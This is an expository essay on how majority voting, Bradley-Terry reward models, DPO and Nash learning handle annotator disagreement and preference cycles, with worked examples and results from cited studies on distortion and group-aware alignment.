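A majority vote removes disagreement from the labels before training starts. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines this in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts that three people each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. Annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In the test set, they disagreed on 950 posts, and on 405 of these (42.6%) they were split only between "hateful" and "offensive". All three annotators found these 405 posts objectionable but disagreed about whether they counted as hate.

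When a majority vote decides the label, a two-to-one split is recorded the same way as a unanimous vote. Suppose 40% of people would call a post hateful and the other 60% would call it offensive. Three people drawn at random will label it hateful 35% of the time, so the stored label depends heavily on who saw the post.

Muhumuza and colleagues trained a small language model, BERT, in three ways: on majority labels, on the proportion of votes for each label, and with a separate output for each frequent annotator. The last method averages the outputs to make a prediction.

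| Training method | Accuracy, agreed posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Confidence when wrong at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Proportions of votes | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| Separate annotators | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

The researchers emphasise that no method closed the accuracy gap. Accuracy is a harsh test here, since a model that predicts the minority label on a disputed post counts as wrong. The difference in confidence is more informative. The model trained on majority labels was much more confident in its mistakes at the boundary, where the annotators had been divided.

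HateXplain also records which words led each annotator to a label, which gives some evidence about slips. When two annotators chose different labels at the boundary, the words they highlighted overlapped by 0.59 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.57 when they chose the same label. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still disagreed. They had evidently noticed the same content, so simple misreading probably doesn't explain their disagreement.

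The overlap does not show that the annotators' values differ. They may have understood "hateful" differently, which the effect of Röttger and colleagues' guidelines suggests is common, or applied a different threshold that day. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate real differences in threshold from noise with only three annotators per post and no information about the annotators' backgrounds.

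### Data that would separate the sources

In the bank account example, the five explanations for the 70–30 split predict different results if the same 100 people judge the answers again. The table assumes that slips and random choices are independent each time.

| Source | Same choice on a repeat | Same choice after rewording the prompt | Written reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 58% | 58% | Often supports the other answer |
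| Non-attitudes | 70% | 70% | Vague or missing |
| Constructed preferences | 58% to 100% | As low as 58% | Changes between occasions |
| Different readings | 100% | 100% | Shows what "helpful" meant |
| Different values | 100% | 100% | Same meaning, different priorities |

Constructed preferences can look stable if the same wording brings the same considerations to mind, so rewording is a useful second test. Real data will usually contain a mixture of these sources, and the 68.0% consistency in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, could come from several combinations of them. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) recommends reporting how well annotators agree with themselves as well as with each other. It found people inconsistent about 25% of the time across four language tasks, according to *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026).

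Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. For 10,000 labels at $0.50 each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They consider 15 to 20 repeats per person enough to estimate consistency reliably, but this seems optimistic. If someone is consistent 75% of the time, the 95% margin of error with 20 repeats is about 19 percentage points, which makes it hard to distinguish that person from one who answers at random. With 100 repeats, the margin falls to about 8 points.

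Options for "no preference" and "cannot judge" would also keep some non-attitudes from being recorded as choices. When *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* allowed ties, 63% of the disagreements were between someone who marked a tie and someone who picked a winner. A forced choice would have turned many of those ties into votes for one side.

Asking annotators to write down their reasons is the most direct way to tell whether they read the text differently or hold different values. It can also reveal differences between annotators who chose the same label. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found from annotators' explanations that, in about 13% of the data, they had given the same label but interpreted the text differently. Written reasons are limited, though, because someone who chose on impulse can still give a sensible explanation afterwards.

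All these checks require datasets to keep every label with an anonymous code for the person who gave it. HelpSteer2 originally published only average scores and later added the individual annotations. An average of 3 on its five-point scale could come from five people who all gave a 3, or from two who gave a 1, two who gave a 5 and one who gave a 3.

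## Comparisons that no single score can reproduce

Even careful annotators with settled opinions can make choices that no scalar reward reproduces. A scalar reward puts responses in a single order, but the choices of a group, and sometimes of one person, may not follow any such order.

### What a score rules out

If response A scores higher than B, and B scores higher than C, then A must score higher than C. Any preferences that follow a score must therefore be transitive. Majority preferences are not transitive when they form a Condorcet cycle, in which a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, leaving ties aside, scores can put every pair of responses in the order the majority prefers if and only if there is no cycle.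 Every longer cycle also contains a cycle of three, so three responses are enough to study the problem.

The Bradley-Terry model has to match the percentages as well as the order. It sets the log-odds of each choice, log(p/(1 − p)), equal to a difference in reward, and around any three responses these differences cancel:

(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0.

Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. Each of the three log-odds is log 2, so they add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08, instead of the 0 that any set of scores would give. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693 however much data it is trained on, whereas a model that predicted the true probabilities would have a loss of 0.637.

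The consequences are worse if the data do not cover the three pairs evenly. If annotators compare only A with B and B with C, the reward model scores A log 2 above B and B log 2 above C. It then predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, although A loses to C two times out of three. If the starting model gives the three answers equally often, the optimal policy at a KL weight of 0.1 produces A 99.9% of the time. If the annotators had skipped a different pair, a different answer would have won. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this sensitivity to the sampled comparisons as a key limitation of RLHF.

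The log-odds can fail to cancel even when the preferences form no cycle. If A beat C two times out of three, scores could reproduce the order A, B, C, but scores that fit the other two pairs would predict that A beats C 80% of the time. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) gives a general way to measure this mismatch by splitting pairwise data into a part that a single set of scores explains and a cyclic remainder. A larger remainder gives less reason to trust a single ranking.

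### Cycles within one person and between people

One person can have cyclic preferences. Suppose an annotator picks the friendlier of two answers unless their accuracy differs by more than one point.

| Answer | Accuracy | Friendliness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 3 |
| B | 8 | 2 |
| C | 9 | 1 |

An annotator might prefer response A to B and B to C because each is friendlier than the next, but prefer C to A because C is more accurate. In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky studied decision rules that can produce such cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) cites his work in arguing that human judgement may not fit the single order that scores impose.

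Cycles can also appear when a dataset pools annotators who are each consistent. Suppose three annotators with different priorities rank three answers to a question about how to care for an orchid.

| Annotator's priority | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Warmth | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

Annotators who value accuracy and those who value brevity prefer A to B. The accuracy and warmth groups prefer B to C, and the warmth and brevity groups prefer C to A. Each majority is two to one, which gives the 2/3 cycle above.

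If the developer knows who gave each label, a separate score for each annotator removes the cycle in the orchid example. Without that information, the developer cannot tell three people with different priorities from one person whose priorities shift between comparisons. Separate scores would not help with the annotator who ignores small differences in accuracy.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds signs of such a mixture within individual language models. It tests strong stochastic transitivity, the condition that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, whichever is more frequent. The models violated this condition even when the study controlled for the system prompt, the order of the options and their labels. Random noise around one ranking could not explain the violations, and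 a statistical model with several coherent rankings predicted the choices better.

Mistakes also produce apparent cycles. If an annotator has a consistent ranking but errs on each comparison with probability e, three comparisons form a cycle with probability e(1 − e), which is 9% at an error rate of 10% and 19% at an error rate of 25%. A cycle among three comparisons, each labelled once, is therefore weak evidence of a cyclic preference.

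### Two kinds of error in a reward model

A reward model converts each prompt and response into a list of numbers, called a representation or embedding, and computes the score from that list. Responses with the same representation must get the same score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use this fact to split the reward model's error into two parts. For a given pair of responses, let p be the probability that an annotator prefers the first, and q the reward model's prediction. Let p̃ be the average of p over all pairs with the same two representations. The average loss then exceeds the lowest possible loss by exactly

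average KL(p ‖ p̃) + average KL(p̃ ‖ q).

The first term, the embedding loss, comes from treating different responses as the same. The second, the agreement cost, is the error that remains when no set of scores can reproduce p̃, plus any error from fitting the scores badly.

Suppose the representation does not distinguish orchid answers A and C. Answer B loses to A and beats C by the same margin, so its average win rate against the two is 50% and the cycle disappears. The agreement cost is zero, but the embedding loss is about 0.06 per comparison. A representation that distinguishes all three answers reduces the embedding loss to zero, but the cycle reappears and raises the agreement cost to about 0.06, so the total is unchanged.

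Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the agreement cost that depends on how common and how strong the cycles are. As a representation becomes richer, the embedding loss tends to fall while this lower bound tends to rise. The same result holds for DPO, and training the representation and the scores together does not reliably balance these two effects.

They tested this on three real datasets: Jester (joke ratings), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human preferences between chatbot responses). They turned the ratings and rankings into pairwise preferences, represented the items with pretrained sentence encoders, and varied the number of dimensions. In all three datasets, more dimensions lowered the embedding loss and raised the agreement cost. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. The results are error curves rather than counts of cycles,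 and log-odds can fail to cancel even without a cycle, so the rising agreement cost does not measure how common cycles are in these datasets.

A richer representation that keeps everything in the simpler one cannot raise the lowest achievable total error, because the reward model can ignore the extra detail and give the same scores as before. An increase at high dimensions must have another cause, such as scores that training has not fully optimised. The safer conclusion from the curves is that a better encoder cannot remove the error caused by conflicting preferences, not that a richer representation is harmful in itself.

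### How common cycles are

Liu and colleagues simulated random mixtures of the six possible rankings of three responses and found that about 6% produced a cycle. The chance of finding a cycle somewhere rises quickly with the number of responses. If three annotators rank at random, a given three responses form a cycle with probability 1/18. A set of 300 responses can be split into 100 separate groups of three, and the chance that none of these groups forms a cycle is (17/18)^100, or about 0.3%.

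Liu and colleagues prove that, with at least three annotators, the chance of avoiding every cycle shrinks exponentially as responses are added. This holds even if some responses tend to rank higher than others, as long as the differences are bounded. The theorem is about a growing number of responses, although Dong and colleagues describe it as applying to a growing pool of annotators.

A cycle among three poor responses does little harm, because a trained policy would seldom produce any of them. It matters more whether there is a Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. Under the same assumptions, the chance that one exists also approaches zero as the number of responses n grows, roughly as 1/√n with three annotators.

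Real annotators may agree much more than these random rankings assume, and some kinds of disagreement cannot produce cycles. For example, if annotators differ only in their ideal length, and each likes an answer less the further its length is from that ideal, majority preferences are transitive apart from ties. A cycle requires a more complicated disagreement, such as one about accuracy, warmth and brevity.

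Elections provide some real data. The first two rows of the table come from *BallotRank* (2026) and the others from *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), which counts sports results and city rankings as elections.

| Data | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|
| 538 US ranked-choice elections | 99.6% |
| 22,309 online polls | 73.6% |
| All elections in the 2022 collection | 86% |
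| City rankings in the 2022 collection | 37% |

An election can lack a winner because of a tie rather than a cycle. In the 2022 collection, a further 8% of all elections and 28% of the city rankings had an option that tied with at least one other and lost to none.

For language models, the best evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. Xing tested whether one score per model could explain 15,001 votes on 32 models. The test statistic was 70.6. It would average about 43 if the Bradley-Terry model were correct, and only about 0.7% of simulated datasets gave a value as high as 70.6. The votes therefore contain some cyclic signal, but the excess corresponds to a loss of only about 0.001 per vote, compared with 0.06 in the 2/3 cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) also found a cycle in earlier Arena votes, among lower-ranked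 models.

Xing cautions that the Arena votes combine many prompts and users, which can create cycles between models. Combining prompts could also hide cycles if those on different prompts run in opposite directions.

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, measured cycles among individual answers, but used language models as judges. In comparisons of long answers to the same question, the rate of cycles was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. A judge with a consistent ranking and a modest error rate could produce similar figures.

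None of these studies measured how often human majorities form cycles over answers to the same prompt. Measuring this would require several people to compare all three pairs among three answers, but preference datasets usually have one label per pair and often only two answers per prompt.

Some developers treat cycles as faults in the data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues correct or give less weight to labels that form cycles and contradict a reward model trained to match human judgement. Their full pipeline agreed with human judgement on 93% of objective cases and 84% of subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for human annotation alone, though these figures do not isolate the effect of removing cycles. This treatment of cycles makes sense for misclicks, but in the orchid example it would override a real preference.

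### When the majority's favourite still wins

A reward model can often identify the majority's favourite even when Bradley-Terry is the wrong model of people's choices. If every pair of responses has the same number of labels, fitting the scores brings each response's predicted number of wins as close as possible to its actual number. Responses with more wins therefore get higher scores, and with one label per pair, a response that wins all its comparisons comes first.

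In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove that, with one label per pair, the reward model ranks any Condorcet winner first and reproduces the full majority order if there are no cycles. They offer these results as an explanation of why RLHF works well in practice. In a three-way cycle, each response has one win, so all three get equal scores.

The guarantee can fail when each pair has several labels. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two people rank red first, green second and blue third, while three people rank blue first, red second and green third. Blue is the majority's favourite, but red wins 7 of its 10 individual comparisons and blue wins only 6, so the reward model scores red higher. Xiao and colleagues propose taking a majority vote on each pair before training. Blue then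 has two wins, red one and green none. This puts the majority's favourite first, but it discards the size of each majority, including the fact that everyone prefers red to green.

The guarantee for single labels also covers only the labels in the dataset, which may not match what most people want. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to each of three others, and a different random person labels each pair. Then A wins all three comparisons only 22% of the time.

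### Training without a score

Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced, replaces the reward model with a preference model. This model takes two responses and predicts the probability that people prefer the first to the second. It can represent cycles because it does not have to give either response a score. Training then becomes a game between two policies:

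maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′).

P(π beats π′) is the probability that an annotator prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the 2/3 cycle, the equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time. Against an opponent that always gives A, this policy wins with probability (1/3)(1/2) + (1/3)(1/3) + (1/3)(2/3) = 1/2, and the same holds for B and C.

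Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning approximates a voting rule from the 1960s called maximal lotteries. Let M_ab be the number of people who prefer a to b minus the number who prefer b to a. A lottery p, meaning a probability distribution over the options, is maximal if

pᵀMq ≥ 0 for every lottery q.

In the colour example, the maximal lottery always chooses blue, with or without green as an option, whereas adding green changes the option the reward model scores highest from blue to red. Adding near-copies of one option also leaves the lottery's chances of choosing the others unchanged.

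The equilibrium is less intuitive when a cycle is uneven. Suppose two annotators rank the answers A, B, C, one ranks them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. A beats B four votes to one, B beats C three to two, and C beats A three to two. The table compares the Nash equilibrium without a KL penalty to the optimal RLHF policy for a KL weight of 0.1 and a starting model that gives each answer equally often.

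| Answer | First choice of | Share under RLHF | Share under Nash learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 93% | 20% |
| B | 20% | 0.4% | 20% |
| C | 40% | 6% | 60% |

RLHF almost always gives A, although most annotators prefer C to A. Nash learning avoids this, but it does not give each answer in proportion to how many annotators rank it first. It gives C most often because only C beats A, which would otherwise be a strong choice for the opponent.

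Nash learning can also fail to preserve minority preferences. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties or a KL penalty, the equilibrium consists of a single response if and only if that response is a Condorcet winner. In one of their examples, a response beats its three rivals with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote. The equilibrium always produces that response, although nearly half of people prefer each rival to it. Liu and colleagues expect Nash learning to keep several responses in most cases, because they find that Condorcet winners are rare when there are many responses, but this finding depends on their assumptions about random rankings. In the bank account example, where 70 annotators chose the efficient answer and 30 the kind one, the equilibrium would give the efficient answer every time.

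A preference model also takes more computation than a reward model. Comparing every pair among 100 responses requires 4,950 predictions, while scoring them requires only 100. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proposes a compromise that divides preferences into a transitive Bradley-Terry part and a cyclic part.

The equilibrium limits how much average utility can be lost in the worst case, but the preference model still learns only how often one answer beats another, not how strongly people prefer it or how good either answer is. When Nash learning keeps several answers, it chooses among them at random, regardless of who is asking. In the original orchid example, a user who wants accuracy gets the most accurate answer only a third of the time.

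## What one score means when people want different things

The cycle in the orchid example arises because the training data do not record who made each comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects an annotator's choice but that the reward model does not receive as input. It could be the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed or the day of the week. People's wishes can also conflict without forming a cycle, and using a single score then means settling the conflict in some way.

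One published example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Most of the users come from richer families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college. A reward model given each user's income could learn that the two groups need different answers.

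### A score as a count of wins

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count. This is a voting rule in which a candidate earns a point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. For responses, it is the average win rate against all the alternatives:

Borda(a) = average over b of P(a preferred to b).

The result assumes that the data cover every pair equally. The fitted scores then rank responses by their number of wins. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO ranks them in the same order.

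In the colour example, this kind of ranking put the majority's favourite second. It can also differ from a ranking by average utility, as in an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues where everyone always chooses the response they value more.

| Response | Value to 60% of people | Value to 30% | Value to 10% | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.57 |
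| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 |

A reward model can score response B above response A even when a majority prefers A and A is worth more than twice as much on average. This can happen if B beats a third response, C, 90% of the time and A beats C only 60%. In effect, the Borda count replaces each person's utility for a response with its position in their ranking, so a response that someone badly needs can count for no more than first place.

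No method of processing pairwise comparisons can always recover average utility. Suppose half of people value B at 3 points more than A and the other half value it at 1 point less, so B is better by 1 point on average. In a second population, half value B at 1 point more than A and the other half value it at 3 points less, so B is worse by 1 point on average. If people choose without error, both populations split evenly between A and B, so the two cannot be distinguished however many comparisons are collected.

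This problem can arise when some responses divide people more than others, as the grant information does. Disagreement alone does not cause it. If people's departures from the average are independent between responses and have the same distribution for each one, the Borda order matches the order of average utility.

The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Someone who wants A to win can vote against its closest rival in every comparison, even when they think the other response is worse.

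### Two criteria in one dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Annotators had picked the more helpful and honest response in half of its pairs, and the less harmful one in the other half. The two halves contained quite different prompts, so a reward model could infer the criterion from the prompt. To remove that clue, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion.

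They then trained reward models on each kind of label and on the mixture. They tested these models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful response.

| Training labels | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy in judging helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
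| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, mixed | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The reward model trained on both kinds of label preferred the harmful response a quarter of the time, because it could not identify when harmlessness should take priority. This is good evidence that mixing criteria can weaken a safety preference. It is weaker evidence about ordinary datasets, since the relabelling was designed to make the hidden context stronger. GPT-3.5's labels also added noise, as they matched the human labels only 63% of the time when the criterion was the same.

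### When noisy choices help

Suppose 60% of users value answer A at 0.6 and answer B at 0.5, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. On average, users value A at 0.36 and B at 0.70. Which answer wins more of their pooled comparisons depends on how strongly differences in value affect each user's choice.

| Choice sharpness | Majority choosing A | Minority choosing A | A's share of all comparisons |
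|---|---|---|---|
| β = 50 | 99.3% | 0.0% | about 60% |
| β = 5 | 62.2% | 0.7% | about 38% |

With β = 50, the reward model scores A above B. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, the optimal policy at a KL weight of 0.1 produces A about 49 times as often as B. With β = 5, it produces B about 157 times as often as A. The ranking reverses at a β of about 16.

Noisier choices give the better result here because, as with a single annotator, mistakes reveal strength of preference. The majority's votes for A partly cancel out and the minority's votes for B do not. When βz is small, σ(βz) is close to 1/2 + βz/4, which is a straight line in the utility difference z. Averaging over users then gives

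P(A preferred) ≈ 1/2 + (β/4) · (average utility of A − average utility of B).

With β = 1, this approximation predicts that A wins 41.5% of comparisons, and the exact figure is 42.3%. When β is large, every choice is almost certain, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

Very noisy choices require more data. With β = 5, about 65 labels are enough to separate A's win rate from 50% by two standard errors, but with β = 0.1 it takes nearly 14,000. Annotators also have to make fewer mistakes when their preferences are stronger, and developers cannot count on that. If everyone clicked the wrong button 10% of the time, however strong their preference, A would still win 58% of comparisons.

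Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, use weights to describe the same effect. Under simplifying assumptions about how responses vary, they show that the fitted reward is a weighted average of people's utilities. Each person's weight is the average of p(1 − p), where p is their chance of choosing one response over the other. RLHF therefore gives less weight to people with stronger preferences. Someone who is 99% certain on every pair gets about 1/25 of the weight of someone who is evenly split.

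Their remedy, the sign estimator, trains the reward model to predict only which response most people choose, without fitting the size of the majority. If people's utilities spread symmetrically around the average, the majority always prefers the response with the higher average utility. In simulations with users modelled on real people, the method reduced disagreement with average utility from 12% to 8%. The estimator would not help in the example with β = 50, where the spread is lopsided and the majority prefers the worse answer.

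### The choice of alternatives

A win rate depends on the opponents. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups and a β of 1.

| Answer | Value to group 1 | Value to group 2 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If C makes up 2% of the sampled answers and A and B share the rest equally, DPO ranks B first, but if C makes up 4%, DPO ranks A first. The ranking changes even though nobody's preferences have, and this happens even with unlimited data.

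Borda scores can also favour an answer that nobody values highly. In another of their examples, one third of users value a long summary at 4 and another third value a short summary at 4. Everyone values a medium summary at 1, and all other values are 0. The long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33, compared with 1 for the medium summary. But the medium summary wins about 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others, so DPO ranks it first.

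To see how often sampling matters, Shirali and colleagues estimated political groups' preferences from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking on 306 questions (20%) and the top choice on 136. For half of those 306 questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to alter the ranking. The 20% is only a rough guide to preference data, because the options are survey answers rather than chatbot answers and the utilities come from an assumed formula.

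### A loss that no method can avoid

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much these effects can reduce average utility. In its model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and compares pairs of responses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with the same β for everyone. The developer has comparisons from an unlimited number of users but does not know their utilities. The measure is again distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the actual average utility.

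If each user provides one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible responses. This factor is 1.08 at β = 1, about 2.5 at β = 5 and 25 at β = 50. Gölz and colleagues suggest a β of about 4.6, which means that users choose the worst possible response over the best 1% of the time. The factor is then 2.34.

Their proof uses an example with one valuable response among many ordinary ones. With β = 5, suppose about 20% of users value a special response at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 80% value the special response at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The minority nearly always chooses the special response, and the majority chooses it about 38% of the time. Overall, every response wins half of its comparisons, so a method can only guess which one is special. The special response has an average utility of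 about 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. The ratio is nearly 2.5, and it approaches the exact factor as the majority's utilities shrink towards zero.

If each user makes several comparisons, a method could in principle look for users who keep choosing the same response. Even then, the bound applies to any method that seldom picks a response that loses a majority vote against every other response. RLHF and Nash learning are both such methods.

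Nash learning achieves this bound exactly. The proof uses two straight lines that enclose the logistic curve. Let L = 1/4, the curve's slope at zero, and let ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β, its average slope between 0 and β. For any two responses x and y with average utilities U(x) and U(y),

P(x preferred to y) − 1/2 ≤ β · (L · U(x) − ℓ · U(y)).

The same inequality holds for policies. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Putting the Nash policy in place of x and the best policy in place of y makes the left-hand side at least zero, so

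U(best) / U(Nash) ≤ L/ℓ.

This ratio equals the unavoidable factor. The argument shows that the loss is limited, but some loss remains. In the earlier example with β = 50, Nash learning also chooses A, so the ratio is 0.70/0.36 = 1.94.

### RLHF under a KL limit

Without a KL limit, RLHF picks the response with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion is then at most the square of the unavoidable factor, or about 6.4 at β = 5. When the policy must stay close to the starting model, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. An example with β = 10, based on their proof, shows how this happens.

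| Answer | Value to 999 users in 1,000 | Value to the other user | Average utility | Wins against the expert answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1 | 0 | 0.999 | |
| Plain | 0.1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.06% |
| Niche | 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.10% |

The starting model gives the plain and niche answers equally often and almost never gives the expert one. Under the KL limit, training can make either the plain or the niche answer more common, but it cannot make the expert answer common. In the comparison data, however, the expert answer appears 2,000 times as often as either of the others, perhaps because people wrote it for the dataset.

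The reward model therefore learns about the plain and niche answers almost entirely from comparisons with the expert answer. Both nearly always lose, but the niche answer loses slightly less often because one user in 1,000 loves it. The niche answer therefore scores higher than the plain one, and RLHF produces it even though it is worth about 100 times less on average. Nash learning would choose the plain answer, which beats the niche one 73% of the time.

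RLHF's distortion depends on how much the compared answers differ from those the model can produce. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues prove in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) that if the two distributions of answers match and extreme rewards are capped, the distortion grows only in proportion to β, which matches Nash learning up to a constant factor. If the distributions differ, the distortion grows roughly as β times the logarithm of the largest ratio between them. This is another reason to collect comparisons on answers from the model being trained.

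### From worst cases to real data

These bounds, like the earlier one for error-free comparisons, describe a worst case that real data may not resemble. The proofs combine extreme utilities with group sizes that make the comparisons as uninformative as possible. A distortion of 2.5 at β = 5 therefore doesn't mean that models usually deliver 40% of the possible benefit.

The ratio also depends on what counts as zero utility. In the example with A and B, adding 1 to every value would reduce the ratio from 1.94 (0.70/0.36) to 1.25 (1.70/1.36) without changing anyone's preferences. To measure the loss on real data, researchers need ratings on a meaningful scale as well as comparisons, and most preference datasets do not include such ratings.

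### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that outputs a distribution of possible scores for each response. Training raises the chance that a score drawn for the preferred response exceeds one drawn for the rejected response. A wide distribution suggests that hidden context affects the judgement. In one version of the method, the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% when the two sets of labels were mixed. The method detected the conflict between the two criteria without data on which one had produced each label.

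Developers can use the spread to be cautious by ranking responses on a low percentile of their scores instead of the average. On the mixed data, one version ranked the harmful response higher 32.1% of the time when it used the average, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model. Using the first percentile reduced that version's rate to 13.4%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The benefit therefore came from using a low percentile, not from predicting a distribution as such.

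Caution is appropriate when one side of the disagreement concerns safety. For a poem or a political essay, it could push the model towards answers that nobody dislikes much. This method also cannot recover average utility in general, because the same comparisons may fit several populations equally well.

Shirali and colleagues show that if a dataset records which labels came from the same person, two comparisons per person are enough to estimate how much preferences vary and to correct DPO approximately. An exact correction needs a label from every type of user on every pair, and it can use only the pairs on which all the types agree. In a test with three simulated types who preferred different lengths, this correction raised DPO's agreement with average utility from 67.4% to 71.7%. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging their scores would use all the data, but it takes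 more computation and storage.

### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) learns a separate reward for each group, then trains one policy to maximise the reward of whichever group fares worst, instead of the average reward. The table applies several rules, ignoring the KL penalty, to the example in which 60% of users slightly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B.

| Rule | Share of A | Utility for the 60% | Utility for the 40% | Average |
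|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's choice | 100% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Highest average | 0% | 0.50 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Best for the worst-off group | 45% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Each user's favourite | 60% | 0.60 | 1 | 0.76 |

Compared with always giving B, protecting the worst-off group raises the majority's utility by 0.05 and lowers the minority's by 0.45, nine times as much. Someone who cares most about equality may still accept that trade.

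Comparisons also cannot show which group is worst off. They determine each group's rewards only up to a constant, so values of 5 and 6 for the minority would fit its choices as well as 0 and 1. With 5 and 6, the majority would always be worse off and the rule would always choose A. Shirali and colleagues prove that only weighted averages, plus a constant, avoid this kind of ambiguity. A worst-group rule therefore needs outside information about how well each group is doing.

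### Different answers for different people

The table's last row has the highest average because different people can get different answers. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) develop such a method for overlapping groups, such as parents and people who work from home. Training a separate policy for every combination of K groups could require up to 2^K policies, each with little data. Their method keeps one policy per group, mixes the policies of all the groups a user belongs to, and updates them together from that user's single comparison.

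With enough data, it achieves the unavoidable distortion factor from Gölz and colleagues for every group at once. The bound compares each group's average utility with what the group would get from its best fixed mix of responses. If the members of a group share a favourite response that the KL limit allows, the distortion approaches 1. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, the worst-case guarantee is no better than before.

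Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They turned the ratings into one simulated comparison per person, then used ratings from other people to measure the results for six overlapping groups. In a second study, a language model rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen personas. The table shows the average distortion for the worst-served group.

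| Method | Coffee | Sky answers |
|---|---|---|
| Group-conditioned training | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Same algorithm without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Random choice, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

On the coffee data, group-conditioned training did clearly better than Nash learning but only slightly better than choosing a coffee at random. Methods that learned one policy for everyone raised average utility while making several groups worse off than random choice would have. Models had more to learn from the sky answers, partly because two of the six were factually wrong.

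These results also show that actual losses can be far below the worst case. The simulated users always followed their ratings, which made β and therefore the theoretical bound infinite, yet Nash learning's worst-group distortion was only 1.28. But the experiments did not train a language model, and the researchers chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at some of the data.

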